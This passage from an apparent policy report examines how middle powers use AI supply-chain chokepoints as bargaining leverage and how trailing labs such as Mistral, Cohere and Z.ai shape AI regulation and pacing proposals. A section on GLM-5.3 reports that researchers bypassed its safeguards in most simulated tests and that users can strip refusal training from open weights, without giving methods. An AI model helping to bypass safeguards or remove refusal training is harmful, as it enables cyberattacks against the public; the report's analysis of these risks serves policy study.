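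Retaliation increases the gain from a deal but reduces the supplier's share, because the supplier has more to lose if the talks fail. The major power doesn't have to carry out its threat, as long as the supplier believes it. But tariffs also hurt the country that imposes them. If retaliating would lower the major power's own outside option by 10, to 50, the supplier would get 20 instead of 15.

In the model, each country is a single decision-maker and both sides know all the numbers, so they always reach a deal. In practice, a major power may not believe that a small supplier would refuse, and the supplier may have to follow through to convince it.

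### Indonesia's bird flu samples

Indonesia withheld samples of H5N1, a bird flu virus that many scientists feared would cause a pandemic. For decades, countries had sent flu samples to WHO-affiliated laboratories, which used them to track new strains and shared them with vaccine manufacturers. Manufacturers typically made 250–300 million doses of flu vaccine a year, and most of the people vaccinated lived in rich countries (Garrett and Fidler, 2007, *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*).

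Indonesia had a strong position because most human H5N1 infections since January 2006 had occurred there. WHO figures cited by the American Society of International Law show 81 cases and 63 deaths in Indonesia by mid-February 2007.

Around the end of 2006, Indonesia stopped sending flu virus samples. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, reports that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. The WHO also acknowledged that others had applied for patents on modified samples without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had already tried to buy the flu drug Tamiflu, but rich countries had bought the available stock. Indonesia wanted guaranteed access to vaccines in return for its viruses.

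Indonesia argued that it had sovereignty over the samples, borrowing from a treaty on biological diversity that lets countries control access to their genetic resources. Fidler thinks this claim was plausible, since no treaty in force at the time required countries to share flu samples. But the biodiversity treaty was meant to help countries conserve their plants and animals, not dangerous viruses like H5N1. The US argued that withholding samples would violate new international health regulations, although these only mentioned sharing "information".

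### What Indonesia won and what it risked

The refusal got results at first. In May 2007, the WHO's member states asked it to create a vaccine stockpile and propose fairer terms for sharing viruses and vaccines. Indonesia sent some samples again that September, but the dispute continued.

Indonesia controlled its H5N1 samples, but in 2009 a different flu virus, H1N1, caused a pandemic that started outside the country. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* (Fidler, 2010) found that affected countries shared their samples without asking for anything in return, while rich countries bought almost all the vaccine in advance. Even governments that supported Indonesia kept sharing their own viruses.

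WHO members finally adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. In *The 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, Kamradt-Scott and Lee considered the agreement a weak compromise. Manufacturers that used the WHO's flu network had to pay half its running costs, and some other manufacturers agreed to provide 10% of their medicines and tests at affordable prices. But the framework excluded seasonal flu, and most of its other provisions only set out what governments and companies "should" do.

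The framework has since achieved more than these critics expected. According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, it has collected $350 million from companies and secured about 11% of future pandemic flu vaccine production. That 11% is much less than poorer countries' share of the world's population, but they had no such guarantee in 2009. There has been no flu pandemic since then to show whether the companies will deliver.

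Indonesia deserves only part of the credit, because the WHO had already launched a plan in September 2006, before the refusal, to expand vaccine production. But that plan didn't make access to viruses depend on sharing the benefits. In an interview published as *One world, one health*, the infectious disease researcher Peter Horby said that Indonesia's objection had forced people to think about sharing benefits fairly.

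The refusal also put people at risk, because scientists needed new samples to check for mutations that would help the virus spread between people. According to WATTAgNet, the WHO's David Heymann warned that Indonesia was endangering its own population as well as everyone else, since vaccines might not match the Indonesian strains. H5N1 did not cause a pandemic during the dispute, but Indonesia could not have known that in advance. If a pandemic had started, the lost warning time might have caused far more deaths than the framework could prevent.

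Developing countries are trying to win similar terms for other pathogens. Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* reports that they want enforceable contracts with companies, which rich countries have resisted. Negotiators now hope to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Withholding AI chips would not put people at risk in the same way, though hospitals and other services that rely on AI could suffer. The closest equivalent in AI would be a government refusing to share evidence about a dangerous model until it got something in return.

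### How long would AI chokepoints take to replace?

A chokepoint gives a country leverage only until its customers find a substitute. The times below are rough estimates, based on comparable projects, of how long a major power would need to replace most of the supply. AI could shorten these times by speeding up engineering work.

| Chokepoint | Where it is | Time to replace | Who has control |
|---|---|---|---|
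| Most advanced lithography machines | Netherlands | 5–10 years or more | ASML, the Dutch government and the US |
| Manufacture of leading AI chips | Taiwan | 5–10 years | TSMC and Taiwan's government, under US pressure |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | 3–5 years | Samsung, SK Hynix and the South Korean government |
| Minerals | Many countries, with much of the refining in China | 2–5 years for a refinery, often over 10 for a mine | Mine owners, refiners and host governments |
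| Sites with plenty of power | Gulf states, Nordic countries, Canada and others | 1–4 years | Host governments, but the US can withhold chips |

ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines chipmakers need to print circuit patterns on the most advanced chips. It shipped its first prototypes in 2006, but mass production with EUV began only around 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine and that people close to the project thought it might produce working chips by 2030. China could be faster than ASML was because its engineers already know that the technology works and some of them used to work for ASML.

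The US is already building a substitute for Taiwan's chip plants. TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024, though with an older process than its newest in Taiwan. It has since promised to invest $165 billion in the US. Each new American plant gives TSMC's American customers a better alternative to Taiwan, but the US would still need years to match Taiwan's capacity and its network of suppliers.

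Taiwan has used chips as leverage against a weaker country. In September 2025, it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the status of its office there, then suspended them two days later after South Africa asked for talks. Taiwan would find it much harder to threaten the US, which supplies most of its weapons and might help defend it against China.

South Korea's position in memory is strong but less secure. Micron, an American company, also makes high-bandwidth memory and is building new plants in the US. Micron would need several years to replace the South Korean companies' output, so a sudden interruption in their supply would delay American AI projects.

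Minerals are harder to assess as leverage because the countries that mine them often don't control refining. The Democratic Republic of the Congo produces most of the world's cobalt, a battery metal. It stopped exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas that October, which pushed up prices. But Chinese companies own many of the large mines and refine most of the cobalt. Cobalt also matters much less to AI than gallium and some rare earths, and China is the main producer of those.

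Data centre sites with electricity are probably the easiest chokepoint to replace. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI got a large data centre in Memphis running in about four months, using an existing factory and gas turbines. A country with cheap electricity can offer AI companies lower costs or a faster grid connection, but many other places can do the same.

### Why the Dutch don't fully control ASML

The US has repeatedly limited what ASML can sell to China. During Trump's first term, ASML planned to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The machine contained too few American parts for the US to block the sale directly, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion article that favours Trump's approach. US officials lobbied the Dutch prime minister and shared an intelligence assessment. The export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

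In 2023, the Dutch government also began to require licences for ASML's better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips. That October, the US restricted two more DUV models because they contained some American parts. tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* reports that Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty. In 2024, the Netherlands took over the licensing of these two models by copying the American rules into its own, so the Dutch government regained the decision on each licence, but on terms set by the US.

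Congress is now considering a wider ban, the MATCH Act, which would cover all of ASML's immersion DUV machines and stop the company from servicing those already in China. The Senate version gives allies 150 days to adopt matching rules, with a possible 90-day extension, and the House version gives them 240 days. If allies miss the deadline, the US would impose the restrictions itself.

The Dutch trade minister travelled to Washington in June to argue against the bill. The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales* quotes him as calling it "exceptional" to take such concerns to Congress. The Netherlands formally rejected the bill in November, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). ASML expects a full servicing ban could reduce its revenue by 14–15%.

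The EU has also objected, with little success. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA* reports the White House told European officials that the bill was Congress's idea. In early December, Congress was about to decide whether to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the issue with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December.

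The Netherlands could in theory threaten to stop exporting EUV machines until the US drops the bill, but the ban would hurt Taiwan and South Korea before it hurt American AI companies, because the main buyers include TSMC and Samsung. ASML also depends on American parts and software, and on German suppliers such as Zeiss, which makes its optics. The US could retaliate by cutting ASML off, which would leave the Netherlands much worse off than if the talks had never started.

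The dispute also shows how leverage over China can shrink with use. Local companies' share of chipmaking equipment sales in China rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. IO+ reports that two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. They still need ASML to service the machines, and without servicing, the quality of their output would start to fall within 12–18 months. A servicing ban would therefore hurt them sooner than a ban on new machines, but it would also give them another reason to stop relying on ASML.

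### Chatham House's four options

In February 2026, Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) set out four strategies for countries that can't compete in every part of AI:

| Strategy | Examples | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Specialise in one part of the supply chain | Netherlands, Taiwan | Large investments in something that may become less important |
| Align with the US or China | United Arab Emirates | Few alternatives if the partner changes its mind |
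| Share resources with other countries | EU | Members have to agree and keep their promises |
| Hedge by using several suppliers | Japan, Singapore | Combining different systems takes expertise and may annoy every supplier |

Specialising gives a country something to withhold, but it does not prevent retaliation, as the Dutch case shows. A country can also lose a promising company to a foreign buyer before the company becomes a chokepoint. Google bought the British AI lab DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss for the UK and recommends that governments give themselves the power to block such sales.

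The United Arab Emirates used its money, energy and location to get a large data centre project and access to advanced American models. Its bargaining position may weaken once the data centres exist, because it can't easily move them and will keep needing American chips to fill them. Chatham House suggests writing the terms of access into an agreement, including when the US may suspend that access. This would help in ordinary disputes but probably wouldn't stop a US president from suspending access on national security grounds.

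Hedging gives a country a better fallback without an open confrontation. Japan, for example, uses American cloud services and chips while paying for Japanese-language models for its government. But a major power may demand exclusivity, as the US reportedly considered doing with Pax Silica, its AI supply-chain group.

### Developing AI together

Sharing could go as far as several countries building advanced models together, much as European countries created Airbus to compete with American aircraft manufacturers. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) argues for small groups of countries with complementary strengths. One country might contribute energy, another researchers and a third memory chips.

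A shared AI model could be useful in negotiations without being the best in the world. If it raised a country's outside option from 10 to 30, the bargaining model would give that country 35 instead of 25, even if the country kept using American AI. It is unclear whether members would pay for something they hoped to use mainly as a fallback. Even the EU doesn't expect to match American spending, and Chatham House doesn't think the EU will lead in frontier AI.

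Members might also defect. France and Canada already have their own leading labs and would want those labs to get much of the money and work. The US could offer one member early access to a better model in return for leaving the group. It could also restrict chip exports to the project, so the project would need its own chip supply to be independent. Airbus had an easier task in one respect, because its governments had decades to catch up with a technology that changed fairly slowly.

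### The Canada–EU alliance

On 30 October 2026, Canada and the EU launched an "Alliance for the Future" at a summit in Montreal. In their joint statement (Canada and the European Union, 2026), they promised to strengthen supply chains, bring their standards closer together and collaborate on AI infrastructure, including cloud services, computing power and models. They also planned to give Canadian companies and researchers access to the EU's network of 12 supercomputers. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney announced public funding for Cohere, Canada's leading AI lab, at the summit.

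Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had proposed the alliance in September, along with making Canada an "associate member" of the EU. Trump said that if he thought the arrangement was "at all a hostile act", he would impose heavy tariffs on Europe or stop trading with it "on many things" (Common Dreams, *Trump Suggests Its Potential EU Partnership Is a 'Hostile Act'*). Carney told the European Parliament the next day that he was not proposing "a third bloc" (Ventura, 2026, *Carney Says Canada and E.U. 'Are Not Fair Weather Allies'*).

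Trump's threat was credible because he had recently carried out a similar one. After trade talks with Canada broke down in August, he put 50% duties on more than $20 billion of Canadian goods, and Canada responded with its own tariffs, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Canadian Foe Takes Brutal Swipe After Unhinged Threat*. These duties came before the alliance, so they weren't a response to it. On the eve of its launch, the White House said only that American and Canadian officials had recently held talks. By early December, there were no public reports of tariffs aimed specifically at the alliance.

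The alliance might give both sides better outside options in the long run. Canada has critical minerals that Europe needs, and EU imports of them rose by 62% in 2025 to €3.3 billion. But The Korea Times' *Carney, top EU official push Canada associate membership and wider alliance* reports that the US still bought 71.7% of Canada's goods exports that year. Carney wants to double exports to other countries within a decade, and until then the US can hurt Canada much more than the EU can help it.

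The partners also disagree. France and Germany were among the EU governments that disliked the idea of associate membership, and France wants strict "Made in Europe" rules for defence spending, which could exclude some Canadian companies. These disagreements wouldn't necessarily break up the alliance, because its members mostly share resources and don't have to confront the US. For the same reason, the alliance gives Washington little cause to change its AI policies.

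### Forethought's plan for bargaining with the US

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes a more ambitious use of chokepoints. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, which could leave the US with almost all of the world's economic output. But the US needs its allies' chips, equipment and diplomatic support to stay ahead of China. Forethought argues that those allies should demand access to frontier AI in return, on the same commercial terms that American companies get.

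Access to AI might be enough to keep other countries prosperous. Companies need factories, workers, suppliers and trusted brands to make money from AI, and most of these are outside the US. If AI companies compete on price, much of the benefit could go to their customers. This depends on AI companies capturing only a small part of the value, and they may capture more if their models can run whole businesses.

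To make the demand credible, allies would need an alternative. Forethought suggests that they be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the US denies them access. This is the row of the bargaining model in which the supplier finds another buyer. But the US is trying to block such sales with its export controls, and the MATCH Act would restrict them further.

The threat would also be hard for many of these countries to carry out. Taiwan can't turn to China for protection because China claims its territory, and South Korea and Japan depend on American troops. The Netherlands has less reason to fear China, but it relies on NATO. The US could also make separate offers, such as weapons for Taiwan or lower tariffs for Japan. Each government might accept because it would expect the others to do the same. Brookings is more cautious and advises middle powers not to cut valuable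 partnerships with either the US or China.

Forethought also recommends less confrontational steps. Allies could host data centres for American AI companies, buy shares in them and use their products so widely that cutting off access would be expensive. The companies would then have a financial reason to lobby Washington on the allies' behalf. This seems more realistic than siding with China, though it makes the allies more dependent.

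The US might also abandon the bargain once superintelligence made its allies unnecessary. Forethought suggests "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if the US withdrew access, though it admits that such ideas would become realistic only much later, if at all. The US would probably treat a demand for such a switch as a military threat. A second proposal is to design superintelligence so that it refuses to help any government crush other countries. This would require the US to give up the ability to retrain or replace the system, which its voters might reject and other countries would struggle to verify.

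### A coalition to prevent superintelligence

Another proposal would use the same economic leverage to stop superintelligence rather than share its benefits. Middle powers would sign a binding agreement without waiting for the US or China. Supporters argue that a country that sides with one of the two has to hope that its ally will keep control of the technology and respect its sovereignty after winning the race.

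Members of the agreement would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside it and stop importing those countries' AI services. If a country crossed agreed limits on dangerous research, members would escalate to sanctions, broad embargoes and eventually complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to use force in self-defence. A country could avoid these penalties by joining a system of inspections.

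The agreement has two features to discourage defection. It would take effect only once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, so the first countries to sign wouldn't have to face the US or China alone. All members would impose each penalty at the same time, which would make it harder to punish any one of them.

These thresholds might be difficult to reach, and they measure the wrong thing. The EU, Japan, the UK, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce roughly 30% of the world's output but have only about 9% of its people. They would need India or several other populous countries to join, and many such countries are more interested in getting access to AI than in limiting it. A coalition could also meet both thresholds without Taiwan or South Korea, which would give it a large market but no control over leading chips or memory. A threshold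 based on control of chokepoints would fit the plan better.

Retaliation is the bigger problem. The US could answer an export ban with tariffs, financial sanctions or the withdrawal of military protection, and China could withhold minerals. A member that left early might avoid the worst of this and sell its products to the US at a high price. The self-defence clause adds little to the coalition's leverage, because no middle power could attack data centres in the US or China without risking nuclear war.

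The plan's supporters accept that economic pressure may fail if a government believes superintelligence is close. In the bargaining model, a government that expects a permanent lead over its rivals might put its outside option at 110. With the supplier's 10, the two outside options would total 120, more than the 100 a deal is worth, so no agreement would satisfy both sides. If the same government feared losing control of AI, its outside option might fall to 20, and the supplier's share would rise to 45. Evidence that superintelligence is dangerous could therefore help the coalition more than several new members would.

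## How labs behind the frontier affect the rules

A company can influence how governments regulate AI without having one of the best models. A trailing lab, meaning one that trains its own general-purpose models but has none at the frontier, has three main ways to do this:

- Releasing weights: it lets anyone download a capable model, which weakens rules that restrict access to similar models from the leaders.
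- Lobbying: it persuades a government that wants a national champion to oppose rules that might hold the company back.
- Setting an example: it adopts a practice that competitors copy and legislators later turn into law.

Not every trailing lab is marginal. Mistral and Cohere are based in countries with little control over frontier AI, but Meta is one of the world's richest companies, and the strongest open-weight models come from China.

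### How far behind are open-weight models?

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Estimates of how far these models trail the best closed models depend on which abilities researchers test.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, makes a similar comparison using cybersecurity tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the institute's own hacking exercises. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an earlier estimate for general ability.

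| Estimate | Date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro (China), 177 days for Amazon's Ergo (US) |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months for GLM-5.3 (China) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |

Raschka's figure will grow by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The figure doesn't predict when an open-weight model will match today's leader, Claude Fable 5.2.

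The cybersecurity estimates are less certain than they look, because some models' scores on Epoch AI's index come from only a few tests, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on the index, between two OpenAI models released in March and April. AISI found a gap in hacking ability of 6–10 months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026.

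Public tests may also overstate how well open-weight models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by 4–6 months on those with public data but by 8–10 months on private ones, possibly because developers train their models to do well on tests they can see. The leading labs also have better models that they haven't released. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead to allow for this.

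The gap between Chinese and American models could widen. The US has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and American labs are trying to stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models could fall nine months behind.

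### What a few months' delay can achieve

Suppose a law makes the leading companies keep a dangerous capability away from the public. If an open-weight lab that the law doesn't cover is six months behind, the law delays public access by about six months. The delay can be valuable, but only if someone uses it to prepare.

Anthropic imposed a restriction like this on itself in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after the restricted launch, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities.

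In research for Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests. Anthropic has a commercial reason to criticise a cheaper rival, but others have confirmed that the model is capable. The US government's AI testing centre rated it the best open-weight model at hacking. Researchers at Epoch AI used it to build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

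Anthropic's restriction on Mythos 5 gave defenders a head start, even though it couldn't keep the model's cyber capability scarce for long. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into attacks (54.4% against 78.0%), according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models made it pointless to restrict the leading labs' models.

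With Mythos Preview, Anthropic, a private American company, chose who got a head start on preparing. Z.ai reasonably objected that open-source developers and small security teams should have such tools too, instead of depending on a few closed-model companies.

### Why a release is hard to reverse

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block users, fix weak safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that the company permanently loses these options once people have downloaded the weights. Users can remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, then share the altered copy. A government can order the developer to take down the download page, but it can't find and delete every copy.

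Z.ai planned to reserve GLM-5.3's most sensitive functions for verified users. Critics told CNA that such safeguards are harder to enforce after a release, because people can alter the model or combine it with other tools.

Open weights also attract users abroad because a downloaded model can't be withdrawn. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two of its models, but a ministry or hospital running a downloaded model would have kept it. Governments that want to limit open weights therefore have to weigh the risk of misuse against their dependence on American companies.

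Open-weight labs influence the rules even if they never speak to a regulator, because officials considering a limit on access have to ask whether a comparable model will be free to download before the limit takes effect. A limit could take years to become law, as the EU's AI Act took more than three years to get from first draft to final law.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the AI Act

The clearest case of lobbying by trailing labs came late in the talks on that law. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models, roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models. By late October, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states were close to agreeing on two tiers, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. On 10 November, a meeting broke up early because France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models.

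Two young companies had encouraged this opposition. Mistral had existed for only seven months, but Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was one of its advisers and shareholders. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the EU should regulate products that use AI, not the underlying models. He denied that the company was trying to block the Act.

Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, made a similar case in Germany. That November it announced more than $500 million in funding from investors including SAP and Bosch. The economy minister, Robert Habeck, welcomed the deal as a step towards German independence in AI.

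The labs had a fair point about cost. A company with a few dozen employees has to spend a much larger share of its budget on documentation and testing than Google does. But if the law applied only to finished products, the companies that built those products would be responsible for models whose training they hadn't seen. Many of those companies were European and even smaller than Mistral.

France, Germany and Italy set out their alternative in a joint paper, which they called "mandatory self-regulation":

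| | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main instrument | Codes of conduct | Binding duties, with a voluntary code as one way to comply |
| Information about models | "Model cards" describing abilities and limits | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content |
| Most powerful models | Same commitments for large and small developers | Extra duties on testing, risks, incidents and security |
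| Penalties | None at first, possibly later for repeated violations | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

### How much the lobbying changed

The three governments did not get their main demand when negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. Emmanuel Macron complained a few days later that Europe was regulating things it would no longer produce, but France accepted the text in February 2024.

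Mistral and Aleph Alpha still did fairly well. The Act spares developers of open-source models some of the paperwork unless their models pose large-scale risks. Its computing threshold for presuming such risks was also high enough that probably few models besides OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached it by then. It isn't clear that the two labs won either concession, because many others also wanted exemptions for open-source software. The threshold gave Mistral only temporary relief, since by outside estimates the model Mistral released in July 2024 exceeded it.

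France's change of position is better evidence of Mistral's influence. In early 2022, before Mistral existed, France chaired the member states' talks and itself drafted rules for general-purpose AI. By late 2023 it was leading the opposition to such rules. But ChatGPT's release in between had given every government a stronger interest in having an AI industry. Italy took the same position without a comparable lab to protect, and American companies also lobbied against strict rules. Mistral and Aleph Alpha probably strengthened an existing worry about competitiveness and gave ministers a local company to defend.

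Later events should make governments cautious about adopting a lab's interests as their own. In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which angered members of the European Parliament who had heard it present itself as Europe's independent alternative. Germany had put the AI Act at risk partly for the sake of Aleph Alpha, which moved away from building its own large models later that year. In July 2025, Mistral agreed to sign the EU's code of practice but also joined a call to postpone much of the Act for two years.

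### Is Cohere an instrument or a lobby?

Canada has gone further than France did in 2023 by putting substantial public money into its leading lab, Cohere. In December 2024 it promised the company up to C$240 million for computing power in a new Canadian data centre. Mark Carney announced further public funding in October 2026, when he launched Canada's alliance with the EU.

Government funding for labs behind the frontier can serve public policy. Cohere gives Canada a domestic supplier for its public service and a fallback if the US restricts access to American models. A government that pays for a lab's computing power can also require the lab to accept outside testing or publish its safety results, which would be quicker than passing a law.

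But the government then has a stake in the company's success. If a new rule delayed Cohere's next model, ministers would have to explain why they were holding back a company they had just funded, and Cohere could use this in its lobbying.

There isn't enough evidence to say which effect is stronger in Canada. Cohere signed the country's voluntary code on generative AI in 2023 and published a safety framework in 2025, but neither shows how the company would react to a costly law. Canada's AI bill died in January 2025 because the parliamentary session ended, and that June the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government would put less emphasis on regulation. Cohere's funding may be more a result of that change in priorities than a cause of it.

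Mistral's experience suggests that a lab doesn't need much public money to gain a government's support. The French state investment bank was only one of many investors in Mistral when France began advocating for it. The hope of having a national champion mattered more than the investment. Canada could limit the conflict of interest by writing testing requirements into its funding agreements and excluding the officials who promote Cohere from decisions about regulating it.

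### How Anthropic's safety policy spread

Trailing labs can also make rules stricter. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to testing its models as they improved and to pausing if one reached a level before the safeguards were ready.

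Others took up the idea quickly:

- December 2023: OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which also tied safeguards to levels of risk.
- May 2024: Google DeepMind published a similar framework. A few days later, sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish their own.
- July 2025: the EU's code of practice asked developers of the most advanced models for a safety framework.
- September 2025: California made such frameworks a legal duty for large frontier developers.
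- December 2025: New York's governor signed a similar law.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains how the company tries to get rivals to copy its safety practices. When candidates accept a job because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that this also works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice just to please Anthropic. He also objects that a company that races to build better AI pushes its rivals to do the same, whatever it teaches them about safety.

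Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, because the British government asked leading companies for their safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and OpenAI had announced a team to work on extreme risks by then. Anthropic's main contribution was an early example that others could adapt. The company was a close competitor to OpenAI, with billions of dollars in promised investment, so its success doesn't show that a much weaker lab could do the same.

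Many companies never fully copied the practice. At the end of 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks, including ten of the sixteen that had signed in Seoul. Z.ai, which had signed under its Chinese name, Zhipu, was not on the list and released GLM-5.3 in 2026.

The laws also leave out most trailing labs. California requires a company to publish a framework only if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. Even companies the law covers can treat the requirement as a formality. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the California law while keeping its own policy.

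Weaker standards can spread in the same way. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not, arguing that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace.

### What the pacing proposals need from trailing labs

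On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proposed ways to control the pace of AI development. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the legislation would cover companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to wait 60–90 days before using a much better model to improve the next one, and the authorities could stop them from training or using models that failed safety standards.

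This plan works only if American labs just behind the leaders obey the law and Chinese labs stay behind, but the Chinese labs don't have to agree to it. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's view from September that the US can slow down only by as much as its companies lead. Anthropic's earlier position gave trailing labs more power. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, so any one rival could have prevented the slowdown by refusing.

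OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. These limits could rise as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It wants other labs to accept the same standards so that careful companies don't lose ground.

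Under OpenAI's plan, a lab far below the first threshold wouldn't have to stop anything yet, but the plan needs the lab's agreement before the lab reaches that threshold, which could be within months. If the lab refused to report its results, outsiders could measure the perplexity of its open-weight models, but only after release, when the models could no longer be recalled.

### Could trailing labs defeat pacing by refusing?

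How labs behind the frontier affect the rules depends on how much of their progress comes from following the leaders. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American labs, but would be 13–14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. American labs also have about 16 times as much computing power. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy and would probably slow down too.

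Suppose the leaders are seven months ahead and cut their speed by half:

| Followers' speed, compared with before | Time until they catch up |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14 months |
| 75% | 28 months |
| 50% | They don't catch up |

ChinaTalk concludes that the US could slow down and still keep its lead, though the lead would probably shrink. The true speeds of progress are unknown, and a Chinese lab might find a better method. Still, a moderate American slowdown wouldn't automatically fail if Chinese labs refused to slow down too.

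Trailing American labs could do more damage because they are closer to the frontier and can buy the same chips as the leaders. If one of them ignored a voluntary agreement, the leaders would have only a few months before it overtook them. So far the trailing labs have mostly been supportive. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI was among those who backed Amodei's first proposal in September. Mowshowitz is more worried that xAI or Meta would comply on paper and write risk reports that reveal little.

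Some smaller companies see pacing as a way to keep them out of the market. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, who argues that rules only rich labs can afford would let those labs shut out later competitors. Amodei's plan would exempt companies well behind the frontier, so the complaint applies mainly to companies about to catch up. China's *Global Times* made a similar accusation about the US, calling the September proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has offered trailing labs much in return for restraint.

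A trailing lab's influence also depends on the danger in question. A lab that releases a model capable of serious cyberattacks can undo the leaders' restrictions within months, as Z.ai partly did. It would have more trouble building AI that improves itself without human help, because that probably takes far more computing power than most trailing labs have.

Chinese labs may have more effect on American politics than on the AI race. Qian asked people in Washington how large an American lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and none had a clear answer. Many remember the shock of DeepSeek's success in early 2025 and doubt benchmarks that show China behind. One impressive Chinese release could therefore end congressional support for a slowdown, even if the model were six months behind the best American one.

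## How dominant actors resist, absorb or bypass pressure

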